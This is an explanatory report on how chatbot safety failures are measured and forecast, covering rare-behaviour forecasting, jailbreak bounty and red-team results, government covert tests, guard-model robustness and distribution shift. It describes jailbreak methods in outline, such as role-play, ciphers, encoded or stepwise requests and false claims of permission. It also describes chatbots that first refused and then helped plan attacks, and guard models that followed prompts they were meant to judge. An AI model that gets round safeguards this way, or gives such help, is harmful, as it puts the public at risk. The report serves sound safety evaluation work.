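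If ten of a million different queries fail half the time and the rest fail once in 10 million, one reply to each query would produce about five failures, nearly all from those ten. A tester who picked 1,000 of the queries at random would have only a 1% chance of including any of the ten. If all million queries instead failed about once in 200,000, the expected number of failures would be about the same, and a tester who took one reply per query couldn't tell the two situations apart. The repairs would be very different, though, because a filter can target the ten bad queries if they share a topic or a turn of phrase, but it has nothing in particular to target when all the queries fail equally often.

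### Forecasting the worst query

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to use elicitation probabilities to predict failures that a test was too small to contain. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, reasoned that if the riskiest query gets worse by a regular amount as the sample grows from 10 queries to 100 to 1,000, they could extend the pattern to 100,000.

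The first step is to get an elicitation probability for every test query. Sampling many replies to each query works but takes a lot of computation, and 100 replies are too few to distinguish a chance of 1 in 10,000 from zero. For most experiments, the researchers instead chose one fixed sentence containing the dangerous information and calculated how likely the model was to produce it, by multiplying the probabilities the model assigned to each successive token. This takes a single pass through the model and works for extremely small probabilities. However, the same answer can be phrased in many ways, so the probability of one sentence is lower than the probability of a harmful reply.

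Next, each probability becomes a score:

score = −log(−log *p*)

Higher probabilities get higher scores, and the scores spread out probabilities that would otherwise bunch together near zero. A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, 1% has −1.53, 50% has 0.37 and 90% has 2.25.

The researchers then took the ten highest scores in the test and fitted a straight line to them. For each score, the line gives the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least that high:

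log(share) = *a* × score + *b*

The slope *a* is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. To forecast the worst of *n* queries, they needed the score that only the top 1/*n* of queries reach. If *Q* is that score, then

log(1/*n*) = *aQ* + *b*

Since log(1/*n*) is the same as −log *n*, this rearranges to

*Q* = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*

The paper's version of this equation has log *n* − *b* instead of log *n* + *b*. The minus sign appears to be a misprint, because it doesn't follow from the paper's previous line, and copying it would give very wrong answers. For example, if the fitted line has *a* = −4 and *b* = −13 (invented values), the correct equation gives the worst of 1,000 queries a score of −1.52, which is a probability of about 1%. The worst of 100,000 queries gets a score of −0.37, or about 23%. With the sign reversed, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 99.8%.

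The example also shows how the method could help a developer. In a test of 1,000 queries, the worst one would fail about once in 100 attempts, and a tester who sampled one reply per query would probably miss it. Among 100,000 queries, one would probably fail in about a quarter of attempts.

The case for a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums such as floods and record temperatures. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three families of distribution, whatever the rest of the data looks like. In one of these, the Gumbel, the logarithm of the share of values above a given level falls in a straight line once the level is high enough. Jones and colleagues assumed that their scores belonged to this family, by analogy with how a language model's prediction errors shrink as it gets more training.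 The analogy makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it, so it has to be tested by checking whether the forecasts are right.

The same line gives three measures of risk:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among *n* queries. This is the 23% in the example.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some chosen level. On the invented line, about 1 query in 1.9 million would fail more than half the time, which is about 50 queries a day at a volume of 100 million.
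- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of the *n* queries once.

The formula for aggregate risk is the one at the start of this section, but with a separate failure probability for each query: 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). Aggregate risk can be high even when the other two measures are low. For example, if a million queries each have a 1-in-100,000 chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 99.995%.

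### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments covered ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological topics. For each, a helpful-only version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out the information. The researchers made forecasts from test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared each forecast with the actual worst query in a separate set of 10,000 to 90,000. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models.

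Forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, gives a higher figure of 86%, but only for forecasts that extrapolate from 900 queries to 90,000.

A factor of ten is a wide margin, and some forecasts missed by much more. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average describe the same set of forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. These large ratios mostly involve tiny probabilities, and the average difference between forecast and truth was less than two percentage points. Confusing one in a billion with one in a million matters little for a query sent once, but it matters more if millions of people send something similar.

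The researchers compared their method with a simpler one, the log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The baseline's estimates were off by a factor of about 250 on average. Underestimating the risk is the more dangerous mistake for a company deciding whether to release a model, and the baseline did so 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. An unbiased method would underestimate the risk about half the time.

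The gap between the two methods was wider for behaviour frequency, which the researchers forecast only when the behaviour was too rare for the test set to show it reliably. The new method's forecasts were off by a factor of six or seven on average, and the baseline's by a factor of 2,000 or more. The baseline did worse because it uses a bell curve fitted mostly to ordinary queries, which makes extreme ones look almost impossible. For aggregate risk, forecast for up to 500,000 queries, the new method was off by a factor of about 20 on average and the baseline by about 300.

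Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller and more realistic experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They took 100 or 500 replies to each of 10,000 queries and checked each reply for a key word from the dangerous answer. Their forecasts of how often the worst query would fail were now wrong by a factor of only 1.5 on average. Assuming that the worst query in public would be no worse than the worst in the test was wrong by a factor of three. When no test query failed more than half the time but a later one did, the method predicted this three times out of four.

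These results are encouraging, but they don't show that a company could use the method to predict failures in a current chatbot. The models date from 2024, and the researchers tested them without a safety wrapper. A wrapper might change the pattern as well as lower the numbers. An input classifier that gives the same text the same score will block a query every time or never, so it would remove some of the riskiest queries entirely and leave others as dangerous as before. The ten highest scores might then no longer lie on a line. The queries were also non-adaptive, meaning nobody looked at a failed attempt and wrote a better one.

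It is also unclear how far the line can be extended. The longest forecasts of worst-query risk covered 900 times as many queries as the test, whereas a single day of 100 million queries is 100,000 times as many as a test of 1,000. Jones and colleagues expect their method to extend easily to such volumes, since the extra distance is modest on a logarithmic scale. But when they used it to decide which of two models should write red-teaming queries, the forecasts tended to be too high, and more so the further ahead they looked. A line fitted to ten points can also change a good deal if one of them moves.

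### What later work adds

Angell and colleagues reduced the number of samples needed to measure elicitation probabilities. They altered each model's activations to make harmful answers more likely, sampled replies from the altered model, and weighted each reply to correct for the alteration. If a particular harmful reply is 1,000 times as likely from the altered model as from the original, it counts as one-thousandth of a failure. This technique, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling for the same accuracy, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies. It measures harmful replies in general, whereas Jones and colleagues mostly relied on a fixed sentence.

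Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to predict the worst query in a set they had kept aside, and the predictions were close. But this task was easier than the one in the earlier paper. They used 30% of 7,725 rephrased questions to predict the other 70%, little more than a doubling in scale. They also split the rephrasings at random, so versions of the same question could appear in both groups. The technique requires access to a model's internals, which outside testers of commercial chatbots rarely have.

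Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) extended the forecasting to repeated attacks. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, they used 100 attempts per question to predict the success rate after 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often two more recent models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long replies, which waste computing power but aren't harmful in the sense that matters here. They generated artificial prompts by turning random numbers into strings of tokens, and the estimated probabilities changed substantially when they generated the prompts in a different way. They warn that their figures aren't estimates of how often the behaviour will occur in public use. The same caution applies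 to Jones and colleagues' forecasts, which describe whatever mix of queries the testers chose.

### Counting failures and weighing them

The harm that failures do arguably matters more than their number. Williams and colleagues report that, in ordinary ChatGPT use of GPT-5.4, an automated grader found disallowed sexual content in 110 of every 100,000 replies and disallowed self-harm content in 3.7. In another 35.2, the model had used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. At 100 million replies a day, that would make 35,200 replies with the calculator problem and 3,700 with disallowed self-harm content. A company that ranked problems only by number would give the calculator problem much higher priority than the self-harm content.

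The grader's errors complicate the comparison. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 27,000, that alone would produce the entire self-harm figure. Still, the objection holds for most failures. A company can tolerate thousands of clumsy or mildly rude replies a day, and a moderately large test can show whether it is within that limit. For example, about 300,000 conversations without a failure would put the upper bound on failures at 1,000 a day.

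Tests are much less useful for the failures that a company can least tolerate. Suppose it would accept at most one failure of some terrible kind per year. At 100 million conversations a day, that is a rate of 1 in 36.5 billion. By the rule of three, the company would need to test about 110 billion conversations without seeing the failure, which is equal to three years of public use. At any volume, to show with 95% confidence that a failure occurs less than once in some period, testers need three periods' worth of conversations without seeing it.

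Self-harm belongs in this group because one reply may be enough. Volume alone matters less for weapons, where someone may need several correct answers. If they need ten, and each query has a 1% chance of working, the chance that all ten work on the first attempt is 1 in 100 billion billion, so even among a billion users, it is very unlikely that anyone would succeed. But a person who can recognise a correct answer and repeat each query until it works needs only about 1,000 attempts on average.

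## How a large public searches for weaknesses

Most people who want a blocked answer will change their query after a refusal rather than repeat it until it works, and the refusal helps them decide what to change. The second premise of the argument is that opponents adapt in this way. Their adaptation weakens the earlier calculations about volume, which treated every conversation as independent of the ones before it.

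### Searching instead of sampling

Suppose there are 1,000 ways to disguise a request for the ending of a novel, and the library chatbot's wrapper stops 999 of them. A tester who picks disguises at random will measure a success rate of about 0.1%. Even after 1,000 picks, the tester has a 37% chance of not having tried the one that works, because some picks are repeats. A reader who crosses off each disguise as it fails will find the working one within 1,000 attempts, and in about 500 on average. He can then reuse it to get every ending he asks for, so the wrapper's miss rate for him rises from 0.1% to 100% even though the wrapper hasn't changed.

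He can search faster if he can learn from his failures. If each refusal let him rule out half of the remaining disguises, he would need only about ten attempts. Real refusals are rarely that informative, but they can indicate which filter stopped him. An immediate block suggests that an input filter reacted to the question. A reply that breaks off halfway suggests that the question got through and the output classifier reacted to the answer, so he can keep his question and ask for the answer in a different form.

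A thousand readers who share their results can split the list and finish after one attempt each. The library can't divide its work this way, because it has to block every way past the filter, while the readers need to find only one. But the library can see everyone's attempts and change the filter during the search.

### How many hours the public could spend

If 1 in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users spent an hour a week trying to get around its safeguards, 12,000 people would spend a total of 12,000 hours on it every week. That is about two and a half times the estimated 4,720 hours that Anthropic's recruited testers spent over two months on the prototype of its classifiers.

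One objection is that most of these hours would add very little to the search, because many of the 12,000 people would paste in a trick they had seen online, get a refusal, and paste it in again. People repeating failed attempts for 12,000 hours might find fewer weaknesses than one professional finds in a week.

The number of skilled hours is what matters. If only 1 in 100 of the public's 12,000 hours a week is skilled, the public supplies 120 skilled hours a week. Whether that is a lot depends on how long a skilled person needs to find a jailbreak, and several groups have measured that or something close to it.

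### Anthropic's two exercises

Anthropic had outsiders attack its 2025 classifiers twice, first in a bounty programme for recruited testers and then in a demonstration open to the public.

| | Recruited testers | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Two months | 3 to 10 February 2025 |
| Participants | 183 active, of 405 invited | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 (90% interval: 3,242 to 7,417) | About 3,700 |
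| Subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Questions | 10 | 8 |
| Feedback | Usually one retry, after learning which answers had passed | An automated grader that participants could rerun |
| People who got all the answers | None | 4 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | 1, and 1 borderline |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |

For the first exercise, Sharma and colleagues chose the 405 testers from 800 applicants and counted a tester as active after they had sent at least 15 queries and been blocked at least three times. To pass, an answer needed at least half the detail of a typical answer from an unguarded model. The testers submitted 113 reports. Nine had passing answers to more than six of the ten questions, but none had passing answers to all ten. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report had passing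 answers to more than five.

The best reports mostly exploited the scoring. Some testers reworded a question until it sounded harmless, and others got the model to write answers so long that they scored points through length alone. Sharma and colleagues conclude that attackers target the weakest component of a system, which in this case was the grading. None of the successful reports used well-known jailbreaks that work on unguarded models. This partly supports the objection, since people who only copied old tricks would have failed.

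In the public demonstration, nobody got the chatbot to answer all eight questions during the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh days. If Sharma and colleagues had planned a five-day test, they would have reported that nobody succeeded, even though participants had already made more than half of their eventual effort. The successful methods included ciphers, role-play and replacing the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless words.

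The two results are poor evidence that the second system was weaker than the first. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, so it was far too strict to release. The public demonstration covered a narrower subject and gave attackers faster feedback. The difference in outcomes could also be luck. If attackers find a universal jailbreak once every 3,700 hours on average, as in the demonstration, there is a 28% chance that they find none in 4,720 hours. That rate is based on a single success, so it's very uncertain.

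At the same rate, 12,000 hours a week would produce about three universal jailbreaks a week. This estimate is probably too high for ordinary users. The participants in the demonstration averaged about 11 hours each, and they could check their answers with the grader, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out if they were right. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged during the week. In a live service, it could investigate people who kept triggering them and then repair the weakness. However, the public can keep searching for longer than seven days.

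The count of 339 people who tried may also leave out anyone who failed the first question, because Anthropic's chart gives the same number for those who passed it.

Willison (2025), a software developer who wrote about the demonstration when it opened, was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal. He thought a method that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues' answer is that building a weapon takes many steps. In their rough model, an attacker with a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step has about a 0.6% chance of getting one at all ten steps.

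That calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker gets one try at each. The public demonstration gives some support to Willison, because two of the four people who got all eight answers did so without a universal jailbreak. Patient attackers can apparently get all the answers with methods that each work only sometimes.

### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested leading models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that the time testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold increase. The testers still found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested.

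*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the head of the institute's red team, gave more exact times. The time needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. It also depended heavily on the subject, with biological misuse taking about five hours and other harmful content ten minutes. Across companies, Davies put the range for the latest models at about 30 minutes to five hours. He attributed the improvement to companies' deliberate work on a small set of dangerous requests. More capable models weren't noticeably harder to break, and capability scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance.

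The most recent figure is from 2026, when the team needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. This is close to the previous year's seven hours, but the two figures concern different models and possibly different harms, so they can't show whether progress has stalled. The newspaper also reports that the team used its own algorithm to send thousands of prompts to another chatbot until the chatbot gave instructions for a biological weapon. An hour of expert work can therefore include far more attempts than a person could type in that time.

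The objection about unskilled repetition is right that the raw number of hours exaggerates the danger, but even a small share of skilled hours can be dangerous. If only 1% of the public's 12,000 hours are skilled, those 120 hours allow about 17 searches of seven hours each. Few hobbyists are as good as the institute's testers, but even if they took ten times as long, they would still find one or two universal jailbreaks a week.

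### The covert tests by US government auditors

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for the US Congress, tested how far people who are not jailbreak specialists could get. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-108814, published on 18 November 2026) describes covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. The investigators posed as ordinary users, according to Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*. They randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a scenario about a bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two to an attack on the electrical grid.

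All four products at first refused requests, deleted information or suspended accounts, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026). Investigators then got around these safeguards with common techniques, including role-play, encoded requests and a series of small, innocent-looking steps. In less than 12 hours of testing, each product gave them information that could help plan an attack.

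The Albanian news site Albeu reports in *Hetimi amerikan zbulon rrezikun* that the investigators began with questions written in advance, which produced nothing harmful. They then got harmful responses by basing new questions on the chatbots' replies. If this account is right, all four products would have passed a test made up of the prepared questions alone.

Most of the individual exchanges also went well. In *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), Kevin Walsh, a GAO director, told FedScoop that one company had classified its responses to more than 300 of the investigators' prompts as about a third harmless answers, a third refusals and a third safer alternatives. But an investigator can discard 300 useless replies and keep the few that help, so a company that looked only at the average could have missed the problem.

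The tests don't show how often such attempts succeed. Each product was tested once, and GAO agreed with Anthropic that the trials were too few for statistical significance and gave no basis for ranking the products, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). The investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience, so the plans didn't come entirely from the chatbots.

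GAO checked the plans through research, site visits and expert interviews and called them largely viable, but the plans had mistakes. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) mentions inaccurate maps and a proposed date that didn't match any scheduled event. The investigators changed some checks for safety reasons and left some instructions untested.

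It is also unclear how much the chatbots added to an ordinary web search. GAO acknowledged that the details weren't new and that many were available online, as CBS News reported in *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026). Its investigators thought the chatbots had reduced weeks or months of planning to hours. Anthropic objected that the investigators had no comparison group working without AI, and GAO replied that measuring the time saved was outside the scope of its work. This uncertainty limits what the tests can show about real-world danger. It matters less for whether the safeguards held, because the chatbots had refused the information and then provided it.

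All four companies said they had improved their products since the tests. Anthropic didn't dispute that a determined tester could get harmful material by lying about the purpose of a request, but it said it couldn't verify the findings. In a letter that Scripps News quotes in *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, it asked for enough detail to reproduce them. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, said its moderation varies by account and that the investigators' paid US accounts were lower-risk than free or foreign ones.

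OpenAI reran the investigators' requests on GPT-6 Astra. It had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and judged that three, just under 1%, fell short of its policies. According to FedScoop, Astra refused the prompts behind all three. Across the whole set, it generally gave more refusals and safer alternatives, though IBTimes UK notes that nobody outside OpenAI had verified this in the report.

The replay is useful evidence that OpenAI closed those particular gaps, but weak evidence of how Astra would do against the same investigators, because they would have reacted to its refusals. They also had to get past the older model's refusals before they succeeded. A fair repeat would give the investigators another 12 hours with Astra.

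### What real attackers do

In August 2026, Cisco's threat research group, Cisco Talos, published a study based on real attackers' logs. Most of the attackers had simply claimed to have permission for what they were asking, as a security consultant might truthfully do, and hadn't used elaborate jailbreaks.

The attackers' simple methods fit the picture of a mostly unskilled public, but this is not very reassuring. People usually drop a method that never works, so the attackers may not have needed anything cleverer. A false claim of permission is also hard to filter, because an honest consultant could send the same words. The logs that reach researchers may come from the more careless attackers, in which case the study would miss the most skilled ones. Separate Cisco research, covered by The Next Web, found that no AI model was fully resistant to questions about biological weapons.

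The skill an attacker needs depends on the product. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, automatically combined more than 60 published jailbreak techniques (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026). It tested each of four models with 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen with expert guidance. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one field, such as chemical weapons.

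| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random combinations | From 500 expert-guided combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Expert guidance made a combination about 12 times as likely to work on Grok and about 26 times as likely on Gemini, but blindly repeating published tricks was enough to succeed on both. Neither approach worked on the other two models, so the objection about unskilled users holds only for the best-defended models.

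FAR.AI describes its attacks as basic and says that passing its standard doesn't make a model secure. A fixed list of published techniques can't include methods that people invent later by studying a model's refusals. The UK institute's testers do invent new methods, and they have found serious gaps in every leading model they have tested.

### How one person's discovery becomes everyone's

In practice, most people who use a weakness will have learned it from somebody else, rather than finding it themselves as assumed so far.

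An early example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Users discovered that they could make it repeat offensive statements, others joined in, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. The company had tested Tay with users and prepared for many kinds of abuse, but it said afterwards that it had overlooked the weakness that a coordinated group exploited. Tay was much simpler than current chatbots and had few of their safeguards, but anyone who runs a chatbot today would recognize this sequence of events.

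Sexualised Grok images spread on a much larger scale in the winter of 2025–26. People on the social network X replied to photographs of women and asked Grok to edit them to show the women in bikinis or nearly undressed. Grok posted many of the results publicly, below the requests that had produced them, so anyone who saw an image could also see what to type. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. X then limited the feature to paying users, and later announced further restrictions on editing pictures of real people.

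The Grok episode shows how quickly a request that works can spread when others can see the result and need no skill to copy the request. It isn't evidence that the public is good at defeating filters, because little of it required a jailbreak and Grok often did what people plainly asked.

Copying also spreads the time spent finding a jailbreak across everyone who uses it. If an expert spends seven hours finding one and posts it, and 1,000 people use it before the company reacts, the search took about 25 seconds per user. The company's main advantage is that a thousand people pasting in the same strange text are much easier to detect than one person using it quietly. Some people who find jailbreaks will also report them instead of posting them, especially if the company pays for reports.

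### Theoretical limits and the value of raising costs

Several theoretical results suggest that, under certain assumptions, no filter can stop every attempt to get around it. In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov and colleagues conclude that no program can correctly judge the meaning of every possible text when users can have the model transform its text in any way they like. They also point out that an attacker can ask for a forbidden answer in pieces that are each permissible.

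*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball and colleagues, 2025) concludes that for some models, no filter with much less computing power than the model can reliably tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, assuming that certain standard problems in cryptography are hard. The limit on computing power is realistic, because companies want filters that are cheap to run. The result applies to filters outside the model, so its implications for a probe that reads the model's activations are less clear.

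Both theorems concern the worst case. They show that some attacks will get past the filter, but not how common those attacks are or how long it would take a person to find one. Even a filter that failed on only one disguise in a trillion would be consistent with them.

The usual reply is that safeguards can make attacks more costly, which is the aim Anthropic set for its weapons safeguards. FAR.AI's measurements suggest that this can be done. It spent about $58 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and about $278 to find one for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but had found none for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 after spending more than $14,200. Someone acting on impulse might spend $58 but is unlikely to spend $14,200. The difference in cost comes from engineering that other companies could copy.

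A criminal group or a government could easily afford the $14,200 it costs to discover a working method. An attacker with less money can take the same request to a chatbot that is cheaper to break, as *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* also points out, so one company's spending protects its own product more than it protects the public. Once someone posts a working method, others can use it for almost nothing until the company notices and fixes the weakness.

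## Users, languages and conversations the tests did not include

A wrapper can also fail when nobody is trying to get past it. Suppose the library tests its chatbot with adults who read crime novels, and adjusts the filter until it catches every way they ask for an ending. Pupils at a local school then start using the chatbot and ask for plot summaries for their homework. The summaries include the endings, and the filter lets them through because none of the adults had asked for a summary.

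Statisticians use the term "distribution shift" when the inputs a system receives in use differ from the ones its developers tested it on. Users may be different people from those in the tests, word their requests differently, or have conversations that differ in length or form.

A filter's overall miss rate is an average over groups of exchanges. If group *k* makes up a share *s*ₖ of all harmful exchanges, and the filter misses a fraction *m*ₖ of that group, then

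overall miss rate = *s*₁*m*₁ + *s*₂*m*₂ + …

Suppose a filter misses 1% of harmful exchanges in English and 30% in Farsi. If 1% of the harmful exchanges in a test are in Farsi and the rest are in English, the overall miss rate is about 1.3%. If users write 20% of them in Farsi, the same filter misses 6.8%. A test ten times as large with the same mix would only measure the 1.3% more precisely. The company can correct for the mix if it knows the miss rate for each language, but it can't get the Farsi rate from a test that included no Farsi.

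### New wording for familiar requests

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten openly available guard models (language models used as safety classifiers) on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but also the largest drop, to 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

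About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with only 10 of the new ones, so a guard that is good at letting harmless prompts through would do worse on the new set even if novelty had no effect. Young also gives each guard's accuracy on all harmful prompts combined, which allows a rough correction. Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and between 29% and 36% of the harmful new ones, so the different mix of harmful and harmless prompts explains almost none of its drop. Granite-Guardian's small drop could come entirely from the mix, but its consistency is little reason to recommend it, because it caught only about half of the harmful prompts in both sets.

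Granite-Guardian also did what the prompt asked, instead of judging it, in 11.1% of its responses. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did the same in 13.6%. Some of these responses contained material the two guards should have blocked, including disinformation articles.

A likely cause of Qwen3Guard's drop is benchmark contamination, which happens when a model's training data includes the test questions. Some of the public jailbreaks in the test date from 2022 and 2023, so developers could easily have trained the guard on them, knowingly or not. The guard would then recognise those prompts without having learned much about harmful requests in general. Young can't prove this, and acknowledges that the guard may instead have adapted too closely to the style of public benchmarks.

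The new prompts may also just be harder. Many of the public ones ask outright for something like malware, while the new ones use the language of business or research. In one example, somebody who claims to work for a supplier asks how to get access to the company's vendor database. An honest supplier might ask that too, so a guard that lets it through has arguably made no mistake. Across all the guards, 96.8% of verdicts on the business prompts were wrong by Young's labels. Ordinary traffic probably contains fewer such prompts than the new set does, so the 33.8% predicts public performance no better than the 91%.

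An output filter can also score replies differently when only their wording changes. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) had a language model reword chatbot replies without changing their meaning, then compared the scores that six guard models gave each version. Scores ran from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), with the threshold at 0.5. In their opening example, a guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a score of 0.98 but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41, so a filter built on that guard would have blocked the second refusal.

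Such false alarms were rare in the main test. Fewer than 1% of the replies that a guard had confidently rated as safe had any rewording that it rated as unsafe. Verdicts on harmful replies were much less stable: depending on the guard, between 36% and 75% of the replies it had confidently rated as unsafe had at least one rewording that it accepted. These rates would be lower with fewer rewordings per reply, and the model that checked the rewordings probably let through some that changed the meaning. But if a person asks for the same harmful thing twice, the chatbot may well produce two wordings of it, only one of which the filter blocks.

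Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to give all rewordings of a reply similar scores, which reduced the variation by about 58%. The improvement carried over only partly to styles that the training hadn't included, such as legal language and pirate talk. In those styles, Meta's LLaMA Guard accepted fewer rewordings of replies it had rated as unsafe, but false alarms affected 10% of the replies it had confidently rated as safe, up from 6.5%.

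### Other harms and other languages

A filter with a high overall accuracy can still do much worse on some kinds of harm than on others. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) combined nine safety datasets into GuardZoo, a benchmark of 32,460 samples covering 15 kinds of harm. Three language models from different companies labeled every sample. They disagreed on about 38% of the samples, either about whether something was harmful or about which kind of harm it was, and people settled those cases. Some of a filter's measured errors therefore reflect disagreement about what should count as harmful.

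The researchers trained guards on most of this collection and measured them with F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and fall with both misses and false alarms. Their smallest all-purpose guard scored 83 on non-violent misconduct, 81 on cybersecurity, 73 on physical harm and 69 on social risks. A larger all-purpose guard had smaller gaps between subjects. A small guard trained only on misconduct by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools) scored 94 on that subject, while the all-purpose guard of the same size scored 81.

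Mo and colleagues also kept two of the nine datasets out of training, one of them a collection of real conversations between users and a chatbot. On samples from the familiar datasets, the guards based on Qwen3Guard-8B and LlamaGuard3-8B had F1 scores of 91 and 90. On the unfamiliar ones, they scored 37 and 66. Harmful samples seem to have been rarer in the unfamiliar datasets, which lowers F1 even if a guard works just as well. But the published scores imply that the Qwen guard caught at least 83% of harmful samples from the familiar sources and at most 36% from the others. A company that compared the two guards only on familiar data would have had no sign that the LlamaGuard one would do much better on unfamiliar data.

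All of Young's prompts were in English, as are many safety benchmarks. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, a study by Pakzad and Nissani for Mozilla.ai, compared English with Farsi. They wrote 30 questions that an asylum seeker or an asylum officer might ask, translated them, and gave both versions to three chatbot models. Three guards then scored the answers against a written policy, which was available in both languages. The two versions of the policy mean the same thing, so the choice of version should not have affected the scores.

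Switching the policy's language changed the scores from a guard called Glider by at least two points on a five-point scale in 36% to 53% of cases, depending on which model had written the answer. It changed the verdict of a guard based on GPT-5-nano, which gives only a pass or a fail, in 10% to 21% of cases. Scores from the third guard, FlowJudge, changed by two points or more in at most 3.3% of cases, but that may only be because it scores leniently. A human reviewer fluent in both languages gave the Mistral model's Farsi answers 3.55 out of 5 on average and its English answers 4.10. FlowJudge, using the English policy, gave the Farsi answers 4.65 and the English answers 4.20, reversing the reviewer's ranking.

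The study used only 60 questions and one human reviewer. It ran Glider and FlowJudge only once, so some of their variation could be due to chance. The study shows that these guards can be inconsistent in Farsi, but it can't provide a reliable miss rate for Farsi, let alone for other languages.

Pakzad and Nissani also describe a danger that translation wouldn't remove. Advice to contact their country's embassy is harmless for most people, but it could lead to arrest or deportation for a political refugee. A filter can't tell these cases apart without information about the reader, and a tester who hasn't thought about refugees won't test for this problem.

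### People the testers did not have in mind

People in mental distress were using ChatGPT long before OpenAI's standard tests covered all of them. OpenAI had tested its models on suicide and self-harm for some time. In October 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT's launch, it announced that it would add emotional reliance on the chatbot and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard tests for new models. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) also estimates the share of users who show signs of each problem in a given week. The table applies those shares to the 800 million weekly users reported for that month in TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025).

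| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Test score, earlier GPT-5 | Test score, updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 77% | 91% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27% | 92% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50% | 97% |

OpenAI warns that these shares could change materially as its methods improve, because the conversations are so rare that a small change in how it detects them has a large effect on the count. Its May 2026 post on the same subject doesn't update the shares. If they have stayed the same, about 1.8 million of the 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026 would show signs of suicidal planning.

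The last two columns show the percentage of responses that an automated grader judged to comply with OpenAI's guidelines in more than 1,000 difficult conversations on each subject. The earlier model did worst on the two subjects that were new to the standard tests, which fits the idea that developers fix what they measure. The comparison is unfair to the earlier model, though, because OpenAI built the new tests around cases that its existing models were handling badly, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. The scores also don't represent ordinary traffic, where OpenAI estimates that the update reduced undesired responses by 65% to 80%.

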